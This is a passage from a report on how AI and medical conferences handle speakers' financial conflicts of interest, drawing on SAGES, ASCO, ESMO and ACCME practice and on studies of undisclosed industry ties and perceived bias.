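| NeurIPS 2026 | Support for the work and outside financial ties over 36 months | After acceptance | All readers | Rules name nobody | No specific penalty; ethics violations can cost a paper its publication |
| ICML 2026 | Conflicts that could seem to influence the paper, and funding | At submission, with a summary in the final paper | Program and integrity chairs; readers see the summary | Program chairs judge relevance, not accuracy | Rejection or other sanctions |
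| AAAI 2027 | Any conflicts, and all financial support for the project | At submission | AAAI, but not reviewers | Rules name nobody | Rejection or removal of the paper |
| ACL conferences | Relevant affiliations and relationships | At submission | Confidential | Rules name nobody | Ethics committee handles cases that others refer to it |
| ICLR 2027 | Possible conflicts, in an optional ethics statement | At submission | Reviewers and the public | Reviewers can raise ethical concerns | ICLR can refuse the presentation |
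| FAccT 2027 | Funding and competing interests, both optional | After acceptance | All readers | Rules name nobody | Program chairs investigate reports of misconduct |

A fuller disclosure form need not be much work. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* includes a completed reporting checklist that names several ties the conference rules do not. It covers past jobs, free access to models, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. Authors must list these whether or not they believe the ties affected the research. This is close to general disclosure, in which authors list all their industry ties and others judge which are relevant.

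*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) discloses its funding and affiliations in only a few lines. One author works for NatWest, a bank, which had no role in the research. A Swiss public grant paid about $70 for access to the models, and no AI company gave any support. With a NeurIPS statement, readers would have to infer the lack of AI company support from the absence of a company's name.

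### Talks

None of the six conferences has rules for reviewing or adjusting a talk because of the speaker's financial ties. Their instructions to speakers are practical. ICML tells them to plan for 12 minutes, bring their own adapter and not bring a laser pointer. FAccT asks for readable fonts and clear descriptions of images. None of these instructions requires a speaker who has declared a job at a developer discussed in the paper to mention it on stage.

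Some ethics rules cover talks. ICLR's code applies to speakers and sponsors as well as authors, and lets the conference refuse to present work that violates it. NeurIPS reserves a similar right, and ACL's publication policy covers presentations and videos. These powers are for dealing with people who break the rules, but a conflict-of-interest review is mainly for speakers who haven't broken any, such as an engineer who openly works for a developer and sincerely overstates what its filter can do.

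ACL also bars sponsors from any say in the choice of papers, tutorials, invited speakers or awards. This stops a developer from buying a place on the programme, but it does not affect what the developer's employees say if they are selected.

### How common company ties are

Estimates of how many AI papers have company ties vary widely. Bosten and Kleinberg found a company author on 27.65% of language-processing papers overall, but the share was 35% at EMNLP, 32% at ACL's main conference and only 18% at workshops. Gnewuch found that about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged funding from "Big Tech", which in practice included any funder that was neither public nor non-profit. That share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The ten conferences included ICML, ICLR and AAAI, but not NeurIPS, which was missing from the database.

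The difference in subject matter explains little of this gap. Both studies cover EMNLP and ACL's main conference, and Gnewuch's figure for those two is still only 11%, compared with about a third in Bosten and Kleinberg's count, although their count covers a longer period.

The two percentages differ mainly because the studies measure different ties. Bosten and Kleinberg used the affiliations that authors list under the title, while Gnewuch used the funders they thank at the end. Google engineers who write a paper as part of their job usually have no grant to acknowledge, so their paper has a company tie only in the first study. A paper by a professor with a Google grant but no job there has one only in the second. Some papers have both ties, so adding the two percentages would count those papers twice.

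Acknowledgments also omit support that authors forget or choose not to mention, so Gnewuch treats the funding data as a lower bound. The NeurIPS exemption for primary affiliations would cause a similar undercount, because searching funding statements for developers' names could miss many papers by the developers' own staff.

Counting authors' wider financial ties can give much higher figures. Gnewuch cites an earlier finding that 59% of leading-journal papers on the ethical and social effects of AI had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. That subject is closer to safety research than language processing is, but the figure covers journals rather than conferences, and an author's financial tie to a company does not mean that the company paid for the paper.

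## How do medical conferences review a talk before it is given, and does it reduce bias?

Organisers of accredited medical courses in the United States have a strong reason to review talks for conflicts of interest. As the pharmacology professor Adriane Fugh-Berman explains in *Industry-funded medical education is always promotion* (2021), many countries require doctors to complete a set number of hours of continuing education to keep their licences, and doctors can claim credit only for accredited events. A medical conference that lost its accreditation could therefore lose much of its audience. AI researchers don't need such credits, so an AI conference would have to adopt a review voluntarily.

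### The steps in ACCME's Standard 3

Suppose a conference invites a surgeon to speak about hernia repair, which surgeons can do with or without a robot. Eighteen months ago, a company that makes surgical robots paid this surgeon $2,000 to train colleagues. Under the rules of ACCME, the organiser goes through five steps:

1. The organiser asks everyone who can influence the content to report all their financial ties to healthcare companies over the past 24 months. "Everyone" includes planners, committee members, reviewers and staff. There is no minimum amount, and ties that have ended still count, so the surgeon has to report the $2,000. People also report individual shares and share options, and company research grants even if the money went to their institution.
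2. The organiser removes owners and employees of these companies, with a few exceptions.
3. The organiser decides which of the remaining ties are relevant. The surgeon might think that a general talk on hernias has nothing to do with robots, but the organiser cannot leave that decision to the surgeon alone.
4. The organiser mitigates each relevant tie before the person takes up the role, and keeps a record of the steps taken.
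5. Before the session, the organiser tells the audience who has relevant ties, to which companies and of what kind, and states that it has mitigated all of them. It also tells the audience who has none. Company logos and product names are not allowed.

The deadline in step 4 is earlier for planners than for speakers, because planners choose the topics and the speakers. If a planner with ties to the robot company has filled a panel with four enthusiasts for robotic surgery, editing their slides won't restore the balance. ACCME's *Toolkit for the Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) therefore suggests that such planners stay out of decisions related to the company, or that someone without ties check those decisions. AI conferences have the same problem with invited talks and workshops, where a small group picks the speakers.

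An organiser may watch for bias during the talk to check whether the earlier steps worked, but this does not count as mitigation because the audience has already heard any biased claim.

The weakness of this process is that very little can count as mitigating a speaker's ties. The ACCME worksheet tells organisers to choose at least one method from a short list. The speaker can give up the tie, someone without relevant ties can review the content, or the speaker can simply attest that the clinical recommendations are based on evidence and free of commercial bias. The audience is told that the organiser has mitigated all relevant ties, whether an expert rewrote half the slides or the speaker only signed a form. An engineer who sincerely believed that a safety filter stops 95% of attacks could readily sign such a form.

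Some organisers are stricter. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) resolves conflicts only by reviewing the slides and handouts. UCSF's *Peer Review* requires a planning committee member with no financial ties to list the changes needed or explicitly approve the content as it stands.

### What a slide reviewer looks for

Reviewers usually work from a form. A template from SIU School of Medicine in Illinois (2026) has yes-or-no questions with space for comments. One is about treatments that are known not to work or whose dangers outweigh their benefits. ACCME also gives speakers a short list of good practices, which reviewers can use as a checklist. Speakers should explain how strong the evidence is and how the studies were designed, present a balanced range of evidence, cover all the available treatments if they recommend one, and mention possible harms.

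Most of this list applies to an AI talk with small changes. A reviewer of the engineer's slides would want to see how the team chose the attacks, whether other tests of the filter found a lower success rate, how competing filters perform, and how often the filter blocks harmless requests. The reviewer could check several of these points against the paper.

Slides are only part of a talk, though. The Indiana State Medical Association tells reviewers in its *Content Review Form* to judge the slides alone because they will not have the accompanying narrative. The engineer could get a carefully worded slide approved and then tell the audience that the problem is basically solved. An organiser could ask for speaker notes or a recorded rehearsal, but this would give speakers more work, and they could still depart from the script.

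### The five levels at SAGES

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) is a useful case because its members depend on industry. They operate with cameras, staplers and robots that companies make, and they often help design them. A meeting that excluded every surgeon with ties to a company would lose many of the people who know the equipment best.

The society set up a task force to manage these ties at its annual meeting. From 2011, everyone on the programme had to disclose all ties to companies. The task force taught speakers and session chairs about the process, with more instruction each year. Stain, Schwarz and colleagues describe how the society then sorted people into five levels in *A Comprehensive Process for Disclosing and Managing Conflicts of Interest*.

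| Level | Speaker's situation | What SAGES did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing to disclose | Checked the disclosure for accuracy |
| 2 | A tie that is not relevant to the talk | Had the session moderator and the task force look at it |
| 3 | A relevant tie | Sent a letter explaining the policy, reviewed the talk in advance and changed it if necessary |
| 4 | An ownership interest | Did the same as at level 3, with the review automatic |
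| 5 | Employee of a company | Removed the speaker and did not allow the presentation |

At levels 1 to 4, SAGES also printed the disclosure and had it presented at the meeting. ACCME has since tightened its rules, so some of the owners at level 4 would now also have to be removed.

The levels save work because the task force reads slides only where a tie could affect them. In 2012, 173 presenters disclosed ties. The task force reviewed 49 of their presentations in advance and resolved the other 124 cases without an advance review.

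The system depends on how organisers choose between levels 2 and 3. At a surgical meeting the choice is often clear, since a payment from a stapler company has little to do with a talk on diet after surgery. At an AI conference, one developer's chatbot may be relevant to half the programme. Organisers would have to review a great many slides if they put every such talk at level 3, but they would miss talks that need a review if they used level 2 too freely.

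### Cancer conferences that rely on disclosure

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) does not normally review the interests of people who present their own research at its congress. ESMO's *Declaration of Interest (DOI) Policy* (2020) separates people who act or speak for the society from those who use its platform to share their own work. People in the first group, such as officers and guideline authors, have to report the rough value of their interests and include those of their households. ESMO reviews the declarations of the most senior people in this group.

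ESMO takes no responsibility for material that outside researchers present, and holds the presenter responsible instead. Each author must declare all financial ties to companies over the past two calendar years, or over the duration of the work if that is longer. ESMO publishes the declaration with the abstract, and speakers must show it on a slide at the start of the talk. ESMO generally does not use the declarations to choose abstracts. If it learns that a declaration was incomplete, it can ask for a correction or bar the person from its events.

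This policy is reasonable for a research congress, where specialists go to argue about new results and acceptance is not meant as an endorsement. Choosing abstracts by their authors' ties could also keep out important company trials. But under this policy, the audience has to judge whether a tie has affected the talk. AI conferences are much closer to ESMO than to SAGES, although ESMO at least requires speakers to disclose their ties on stage.

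In 2013, the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) adopted general disclosure, which requires people to list all their industry ties. Disclosure covers eleven compulsory categories, including jobs, shares, consulting, research funding, patents and travel. ASCO's two main reasons for the rule are that members can keep one record and reuse it for every journal article, talk and committee, and that they no longer decide for themselves which ties are relevant.

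Under ACCME's rules, the organiser, not the speaker, decides which companies are relevant to the talk, while ASCO's general disclosure leaves this to the audience. The difference matters when the list is long, because a listener who sees 12 company names has to know which company makes the drug under discussion, or its main competitor. An organiser can look this up in advance.

ASCO goes further for education sessions. It acknowledges in *Disclosure of Relationships with Companies* that disclosure alone cannot manage some ties, and its *Implementation Plan to Manage Relationships with Companies for Continuing Education Activities* (2021) lists other options. ASCO can replace a speaker, give the sensitive topic to another panelist, or review the slides in advance. It can also send a letter giving the criteria for a balanced talk and warning that the session may be audited. The auditor or session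 chair can stop a biased talk. At accredited events, a first breach of the rules leads to a warning and, if needed, a request for corrected slides, and a second leads to a two-year ban.

So ASCO requires more of lectures that tell doctors how to treat patients than of reports of new research. An AI conference could make a similar distinction, because a tutorial on securing a chatbot or an invited talk on whether current models are safe carries more of the conference's authority than one of several thousand posters.

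ASCO's definition of relevance could also help with general-purpose AI models. A company tie is relevant if the session deals directly with the company's drug, technology or biological target, but not if the session and the company's product merely share a disease area. When ASCO judges the risk of bias, it considers whether the session compares many treatments or concentrates on one. By analogy, a tie to a developer would be relevant to a talk that tests the developer's filter, but not to every talk about chatbots. A talk about that filter alone would need more attention than a talk comparing ten filters. This rule would miss some cases, such as a talk arguing for regulation that would suit the developer, so organisers would still need to use judgement.

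### What happened to perceived bias at SAGES

Unusually, SAGES has published figures from before and after it introduced its process. After each annual meeting, it sent attendees an anonymous survey that asked about bias. The table combines figures from the conference abstract and the article by Stain and colleagues (2015) in *Surgical Endoscopy*.

| Year | Presenters disclosing ties | Talks reviewed in advance | Talks changed | Speakers replaced | Attendees reporting bias |
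|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Before the process | – | – | – | 20 of 427 (4.7%) |
| 2009 | Before the process | – | – | – | 37 of 596 (6.2%) |
| 2010 | Before the process | – | – | – | 38 of 856 (4.4%) |
| 2011 | 68 of 484 (14%) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 of 802 (2.2%) |
| 2012 | 173 of 523 (33%) | 49 | 8 | 1 | 10 of 797 (1.2%) |
| 2013 | 190 of 454 (42%) | 93 | 20 | 0 | 11 of 717 (1.5%) |

Across all years, there were 95 reports of bias from 1,879 attendees (5.1%) before the process and 39 from 2,316 (1.7%) afterwards. If the answers were independent, chance is very unlikely to explain the fall. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points.

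The reviewers changed 8 of the 49 talks they reviewed in 2012 and 20 of the 93 in 2013, or about one in five overall. They almost never had to replace a speaker. This is evidence that a society can review dozens of talks and keep nearly all of its speakers. It is unclear from the counts whether a typical change removed a misleading claim or a company logo.

### Why the fall says little about slide review

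About three quarters of the drop in reported bias, from 5.1% to 1.4%, came before SAGES had altered any talks. In 2011, the task force reviewed only six presentations, altered none and replaced nobody, yet reports of bias fell to 2.2%. Over the next two years combined, it altered 28 talks, and the figure was 1.4% (21 of 1,514). A difference the size of that remaining drop would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Between 2012 and 2013, the number of altered talks more than doubled and reported bias rose slightly.

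The process may still have worked by leading speakers to remove the sales pitch themselves, because they expected a colleague to look at their slides. SAGES was also already educating its speakers in 2011 and requiring them to disclose their ties. If so, much of the benefit came from the instruction and the prospect of a review, and a conference that cannot read every talk might still get that benefit.

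But these numbers could have other explanations. Attendees who hear that the society has a new process may trust the meeting more, even if the talks are no different. Surgeons everywhere may also have become more careful after the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 required companies to publicly report their payments to doctors. SAGES had no comparison group, such as a second surgical meeting without the new process, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

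Davis, Galliher and colleagues report in *Evaluating Conflicts of Interest in Research Presented in CME Venues* that ACCME told organisers in 2004 to resolve conflicts as well as disclose them. The SAGES figures therefore compare a stricter process with the society's practice before 2011, which may have included some checks.

Attendees also chose whether to answer the survey. The number of replies doubled between 2008 and 2010, so the mix of respondents may have changed. If the new respondents were less interested in the subject than the earlier ones, the share reporting bias would fall even if the talks had not improved. This cannot be the whole explanation, because reports of bias halved between 2010 and 2011 while the number of replies barely changed.

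The society was also evaluating its own process. Erin Schwarz, the second author of both reports, is listed as the committee's staff member in SAGES's *Agenda Conflict of Interest Committee* (2025). Schwarz and the other authors had reason to want the process to succeed, which is the kind of secondary interest it is meant to manage. The conference abstract states that the process reduced perceived bias to between 1.2% and 1.5%, but this range omits the 2011 figure of 2.2%. The journal version includes that year and concludes, more modestly, that a meeting can include speakers with company ties and still minimise perceived bias.

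Later writers have kept some of this caution. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2025) describes the rise in disclosure as correlated with the fall in perceived bias, but does not test the link again. A review can act only on ties that the organiser knows about. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2026) found that about half of the SAGES authors with large company payments in 2023 and 2024 disclosed none of them.

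The SAGES committee still had an annual bias report on its agenda in September 2025. If the society published all of these reports, outsiders could see whether perceived bias rose or fell with the number of talks the society changed, which would be better evidence than six years of data with one break in the middle.

### Can listeners tell when a talk is biased?

Hardly anyone reports bias after a medical course, whatever the organiser does. *Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians* analysed more than a million surveys from online courses and found that 0.63% of doctors perceived bias. The figure was 0.84% for courses with company funding and 0.48% for the others. According to the trade magazine MM&M, a Cleveland Clinic study of 197 industry-backed courses from 2007 found that 97.3% to 99.2% of learners considered them satisfactorily free of commercial bias.

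These surveys covered single courses, while the SAGES survey covered a whole meeting, which has more talks to object to. Given that difference, the 1.7% at SAGES after 2010 looks fairly ordinary, and the earlier 5.1% looks high. The process may have brought an unusually high rate down to a normal one. A conference that starts at 1% would have very little room to improve on this measure.

The low figures could mean the courses were fair or that listeners missed the bias. Michael Steinman led a UCSF study in which doctors overwhelmingly called the events unbiased. He told American Medical News (2010) that bias can be subtle, even subconscious, and that participants may not have been able to see it.

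*The Accuracy of Drug Information From Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives* (1995) checked 106 statements that drug company representatives made in presentations at a university teaching hospital. Twelve were inaccurate, and all 12 favoured the company's own drug. The researchers also surveyed 27 doctors who had attended. Only seven recalled hearing any false statement, and ten said that information from representatives influenced what they prescribed.

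The representatives also made 15 statements about competitors' drugs, all of them accurate but none favourable. A listener who checked only for false statements would have missed the one-sided picture they gave together. A developer's talk could describe a rival's model in the same way.

The study was small, and forgetting a false statement is different from failing to notice it. Doctors may also be less suspicious of a fellow doctor at a conference than of a sales representative, in which case they would miss even more false statements at the conference.

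Fugh-Berman goes further and argues that doctors cannot detect commercial bias at all. The best evidence in the essay is an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to read either an educational article sponsored by a company that made fentanyl, a powerful opioid, or an independent guideline on chronic pain. When asked for the main messages, readers of the sponsored article wrote about the benefits and mostly left out addiction and other serious harms. Readers of the guideline noted that opioids can cause addiction and death, and that there was little evidence for using them for chronic pain.

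Random assignment makes it likely that the texts caused the difference. Readers of the sponsored article could not know what was missing from it, so asking them whether it was biased would have helped little.

Fugh-Berman discloses working as a paid expert witness for people who sue drug and device companies, which creates a stake in the argument. The essay's claim that every study designed to detect bias has found some is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers tend to examine courses they already suspect, such as those on opioids or testosterone. It does not establish the title's claim that all company-funded teaching is promotion. But the essay gives good reasons not to treat a survey that finds no bias as proof that a talk was unbiased.

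Fugh-Berman also criticises the checklists that experts use to look for bias, which cover matters such as brand names, logos, missing citations and whether the speaker discusses harms. In her view, a competent company avoids the obvious mistakes and instead shapes how doctors think about a disease years before the drug goes on sale. A speaker presenting AI research could do something similar by defining "safety" only as a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. Every number on the slides might be right, and a reviewer using a checklist would probably approve them.

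### Can reviewers do better?

A trained reviewer might catch bias that listeners miss. The most direct test of this is a 2008 pilot study by Davis and colleagues, which was independent of SAGES. They looked at 236 research abstracts from two American family-medicine meetings in 2005 and found 18 whose authors had declared a possible conflict. They added one more after a team member noticed an undeclared conflict during a talk.

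Two trained monitors attended each of the 19 presentations, but only one knew about the speaker's industry tie. Separately, a reviewer read the slides before and after learning about the tie. Two presenters did not send their slides despite several requests, so organisers who plan to review talks should expect some slides to be missing.

The two monitors often disagreed, even about simple matters. They gave different answers for 9 of the 19 talks when asked whether the talk mentioned any product available from only one company. They also disagreed on 9 talks when asked whether the speaker had presented reasonable evidence for every position. In 7 of those 9, the monitor who did not know about the tie was convinced, while the one who knew was unconvinced or unsure.

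The slide reviewers were more consistent, partly because each was compared with their own earlier answer, but they still changed their minds about the evidence for 6 of the 17 talks. Across both groups, evaluators found the evidence reasonable in 64% of cases when they did not know about the tie and in 44% when they did.

Knowing about a tie may have helped the evaluators see real weaknesses, or it may have made them suspicious of sound work. The study does not show which, because nobody independently established which talks were biased. Each talk also had only one monitor of each kind, so some of the disagreement may reflect two people's different standards. Davis and colleagues urge caution because of the small numbers. They add that the evaluators were not necessarily experts in the subject and might not have recognised that a speaker had left out data.

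They deliberately did not survey the audience. At one of the two organisations, attendees' earlier ratings had varied widely and often differed from those of monitors trained to look for bias. This is a serious problem for the SAGES result, which rests entirely on attendees' ratings.

The study suggests that AI conferences should use at least two reviewers for an important talk and choose people who know the technical area. A reviewer who has built similar filters will notice that the engineer tested only old attacks, which a staff member with a checklist may miss.

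### What a better test would look like

No conference seems to have reviewed a random half of its talks by speakers with relevant ties and compared them with the other half. An audience survey would be a poor way to measure the effect of review. If 2% of listeners normally perceive bias and review cuts this to 1%, the conference would need about 2,300 answers for each half, as many as SAGES collected from 2011 to 2013, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold.

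Experts could show more clearly, and with far fewer talks, whether review reduces bias by comparing slides from before and after it. The conference would keep both versions, remove anything that identifies which is which, and ask specialists to check each against the paper. They would count the claims that go beyond the results and the important limitations that are missing. SAGES could have done this with the 28 talks it altered.

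AI conferences are well placed to test whether reviewing slides before a talk reduces bias, because an oral presentation normally has a refereed paper behind it and sometimes public code. If an engineer's first slides claimed that a filter "stops 95% of attacks" and the revised ones said "95% of 400 known attacks, in English", specialists could easily score the difference. Invited talks would be harder to test because there may be no paper to compare the slides with.

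Reviewing slides can correct a conclusion that goes further than the data, but it cannot correct for selective publication. If a company ran 20 tests and published only one, the slides could match the paper and a reviewer would have no reason to object.

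## Are disclosures complete, and do they change how work is judged?

Conflict-of-interest reviews start from what researchers disclose about themselves. In American medicine, outsiders can check those disclosures because drug and device companies have to report the same payments separately. The US government publishes the companies' figures in a database called Open Payments, which dates from 2013. Anyone can look up a doctor and see which companies paid them and how much.

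### Surgeons' slides and companies' records

Research talks at the 2023 and 2024 SAGES surgical meetings had 1,588 authors. Chhabra and colleagues checked 683 of them in the Open Payments database, which does not cover the rest: trainees, researchers who were not doctors, and doctors from outside the United States. Of the 683, 165 had received more than $10,000 from companies in the two years before the meeting. Only 83 of those 165, about half, disclosed any company tie in the presentation.

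The paper also reports that 88% of authors disclosed properly. Both figures come from the same counts:

- Of the 165 authors with large payments, 83 disclosed a tie (50%).
- Of all 683 authors, 601 either disclosed a tie or had no large payment to disclose (88%).

The 88% compliance rate includes 518 authors who had not received more than $10,000 and so counted as compliant whatever their slides showed. If no author above that threshold had disclosed anything, the rate would still have been 76%. The 50% disclosure rate among authors above the threshold is therefore the better guide to whether an audience will hear about a large payment.

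Authors who disclosed payments often left some out. Nearly half of those with large payments had received money from a company not listed on their slide. Among authors who received more than $10,000, the median was $37,500, and one received more than $1.35 million.

Some of the half who disclosed nothing may not have broken a rule. Chhabra and colleagues counted "no relevant disclosures" as a failure to disclose, but ACCME requires only relevant ties to be disclosed to the audience. The team thinks societies should ban the phrase and let the audience decide what is relevant. Junior researchers also give some of the talks, and they may not know what companies have paid their senior co-authors.

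Open Payments sometimes credits a payment to the wrong doctor. It lists payments to Atul Madan, a member of the team, that probably went to someone else with the same name. The check also didn't cover shares or relatives' jobs, so it missed some ties.

Even complete disclosure slides would hide how payments can concentrate in a few topics and companies, because listeners see the slides one speaker at a time. In their paper on the 2023 meeting, Chhabra and colleagues cite an earlier check of the society's 2018 speakers. It found that payments connected with robotics and hernia repair came to over $5 million, more than 80% of the total for the meeting. One robot maker had paid nearly $2 million of it. A conference could show such a pattern by publishing all its speakers' ties in a single list, sorted by company.

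### Seven seconds

The organisers of EuroPerio, a large international conference on gum disease, gave speakers a standard disclosure form to show. Faggion (2026), in *Transparency and conflicts of interest disclosure at an international periodontology conference*, checked recordings of about 160 speakers at the 2025 meeting. Of these, 79 (48.5%) made no statement about conflicts, 49 said they had none, and 32 declared at least one. The median statement lasted seven seconds, although some speakers had ties to more than ten companies.

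Only six of 163 invited speakers mentioned a possible conflict on the conference website, and they did so vaguely, for instance by referring to grants from "private sources". One speaker's biography still contained the organisers' instructions for writing it, so probably nobody had checked the page.

Faggion could not find out whether the speakers who made no disclosure had ties. Some may have skipped the disclosure slide because they had nothing to declare, but the audience could not tell them from speakers who were hiding a conflict. Faggion therefore thinks speakers should also say when they have no conflicts. The figure for declared conflicts is probably too low, because some speakers said they had none while their slides listed company grants or fees.

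Other medical meetings have similar gaps. Faggion cites a study of several conferences in which 29% of talks had no disclosure. Faggion also cites a check of a 2018 dental implant conference against Open Payments. It found that 35 of 43 speakers had received implant-related payments that they had not disclosed on the conference website.

Speakers with the most to disclose may give the audience the least time to read it. In *Assessment of Comprehensibility of Industry Conflicts of Interest and Disclosures*, Martin and Hunt (2021) timed the disclosure slides in 240 talks at the largest multiple sclerosis conference. They called a slide readable if someone reading at an average speed of 3.8 words a second could finish it before it disappeared.

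| Companies the speaker declared | Talks | Average time on screen | Readable slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 6.0 seconds | 37% |
| 1 to 9 | 160 | 4.7 seconds | 11% |
| 10 or more | 23 | 2.9 seconds | 0% |

In the last group, the audience would have had to read about 40 words a second. At that rate, a slide shown for 2.9 seconds holds roughly 115 words, which would take an average reader half a minute.

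Speakers with more ties tended to show their disclosures for less time, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.24) and does not show that they were trying to hide anything. Someone with 15 companies to list may assume that nobody will read them. Either way, the live audience learns nothing from the disclosure, though people watching the recording can pause it.

Martin and Hunt want short, standardised statements, while Chhabra and colleagues want disclosures to list every company and the dollar amounts. A conference could satisfy both by publishing the full list in the programme, as Faggion suggests, and having speakers state only the interests relevant to their talk. For an engineer, that could be "I work for the company that sells this filter," which takes about three seconds to say.

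### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The best evidence on technology research comes from Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2026 study of 295 social media papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals. The team looked for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received funding from one of them, or written a paper with one of their employees. A tie counted only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

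Although 49% of the papers had such ties, only 20% showed one in the authors' affiliations, the acknowledgments or the statement of competing interests. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, about 95 (42%) had a tie. Disclosure did not clearly improve over time.

These figures depend on what counts as a tie. The most common kind was a past paper with a company employee, which many researchers would not consider a competing interest. A professor who once wrote a paper with someone at Google has a much weaker reason to please the company than one who depends on its grants. The team also counted funding from any of the four companies, even if the paper was about a different company's platform, arguing that a study of a competitor's product warrants disclosure too. The mix of jobs, funding and joint papers was similar in the papers that disclosed ties and those that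 did not, so honest disagreement about whether joint papers count can't explain all of the missing disclosures.

In other ways, the 49% is too low. The team had no record of consulting fees, shares, board seats or gifts, and it missed most of the funding too. When it compared public records with the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, it found only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. Many of the missing years probably belong to people already known to have ties, so the share of papers with ties can't be scaled up by the same proportion.

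Bak-Coleman and colleagues have not released their data because they could not anonymise the researchers in it, so nobody else can check individual cases. They disclose their own ties, which include a past Meta grant and Microsoft's support for a centre where two of them work. It is unclear whether less prestigious journals have as many undisclosed ties. Companies may seek out well-known researchers, or may help the researchers they support become well known.

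### Editors and reviewers with the same ties

Some journal editors, who could in theory correct for an author's conflict by choosing independent reviewers, had ties to the same companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers and found that 34% had a tie at some time, compared with 21% of authors. Editors with current ties handled 35% of these papers, and none of the published articles disclosed those ties.

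Editors are also supposed to step aside when an author is a recent collaborator. Among editors with company ties, 11% of the papers they handled were by a recent co-author. The team found no such case among editors without company ties.

Reviewers are normally anonymous, but some of the papers named theirs. About 30% of the 82 named reviewers had a recent tie. Those reviewers may have disclosed it to the editor privately, and reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't.

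From these figures, the team estimated how much of the research had passed through no one with a company tie. It knew of ties among authors or editors for 194 of the 295 papers. For the rest, it assumed two reviewers each. If 30% of reviewers have ties, the chance that at least one of two has a tie is

1 − 0.7² = 0.51, or 51%.

Adding these papers brings the share with a company tie among their authors, editor or reviewers to roughly 80%. The estimate is rough because it applies the rate from 82 volunteers to everyone else. It also treats a single past paper with a Google employee the same as ten years of funding.

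At AI conferences, area chairs have a role similar to that of journal editors. A count like this would be harder to make there, because outsiders do not know who reviewed which paper. If a developer's grant holders often serve as area chairs, disclosure by authors would address only part of the problem.

### No Open Payments for AI

AI seems to have no equivalent of Open Payments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had to piece together their evidence from a catalogue of published papers, companies' award announcements, and CVs. These sources show a tie only if somebody chooses to publish it. Open Payments works because the company must report the payment even if the doctor would rather keep it quiet.

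If the imaginary professor who tested Larkspur's chatbot left the company's free credits out of the paper, and Larkspur never announced them, a conference would have no other record to check the paper against. This makes the studies of surgeons hard to repeat in AI, so nobody knows whether AI researchers disclose more or less than half of their large payments.

A register for AI would also have to cover help that has no obvious price, such as early access to a model. Even in medicine, which has good records, Chhabra and colleagues found checking disclosures against them so laborious that they do not recommend it as a routine job for surgical societies. They would prefer software that fills in each speaker's disclosure from the database, but an AI conference could not build this without a similar database.

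### Why does work with company ties get better places?

At cancer conferences, research with company ties is more likely to reach the main stage. Beverly Moy and colleagues studied 20,718 abstracts from ASCO's annual meetings in 2006 and from 2008 to 2011, as Medical Xpress' *Funding influences exposure and review of cancer research* (2013) reports. At least one author had declared a financial tie on 36% of them. Compared with ordinary posters, these abstracts were more common in every more prominent part of the programme:

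| Place in the programme | Odds ratio for abstracts with ties |
|---|---|
| Plenary session | 7.3 |
| Clinical science symposium | 2.2 |
| Oral presentation | 1.9 |
| Poster discussion | 1.7 |

An odds ratio of 1.9 means that if abstracts without ties got one talk for every ten ordinary posters, abstracts with ties got about two. The odds ratio of 7.3 for plenary sessions is based on much less data than the others because those sessions have room for only a few abstracts.

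Reviewers also gave the abstracts with ties slightly better scores, averaging 2.62 compared with 2.73 for those without, on a scale from 1 to 5 where lower is better. In a related analysis, Fox Chase's *More Cutting-Edge Cancer Research Supported by Industry* (2012) reports that the share of presented work with a tie rose from 39% in 2006 to 48% in 2011.

One explanation is quality. Companies pay for many of the large, expensive trials of new drugs, whose results can change how doctors treat patients, and they want to work with the best researchers. Healio's *Studies review extent, disclosure of industry relationships* (2016) describes an article in which Nipp and Moy warn against assuming that financial ties amount to unwarranted bias and point out that the ties can also have good effects.

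The other explanation is that reviewers and programme committees favour industry-funded work. They may have ties to the companies that fund it, or may have come to share those companies' view of which questions are important. A company can also pay for better writing and statistics, which could make an average study look good.

The ASCO figures are observational and don't separate a company's influence from the size or design of the study, so they fit both explanations. Social media research has the same difficulty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with company ties received about twice as much attention as others, counting citations, news and policy documents, but they could not tell whether the cause was better data, publicity or the researchers' fame.

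If developers' safety papers got most of the talks at an AI conference, that could well be because the papers were more interesting, since developers have more computing power and newer models than most universities. That would be a fair reason to choose them, but the audience would still hear mostly from people with something to sell.

### Do readers discount work when they know who paid?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The idea is that people who know about a tie will read the work more carefully. They do need to be told. In *Conflict of Interest in Spine Research Reporting*, three researchers read 76 abstracts from a spine meeting without seeing the disclosures and could not tell which ones had company ties.

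The three also rated how favourable each result was and found no link between ties and favourable results. This is weak evidence that ties are harmless, because 79% of the abstracts had them, leaving only about 16 without ties for comparison.

The trial showing the clearest effect of disclosure on readers is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012). The researchers asked 269 doctors to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. They randomly varied the quality of the trial and the funding disclosure. Some summaries mentioned no funding, some named the US government's National Institutes of Health, and some named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

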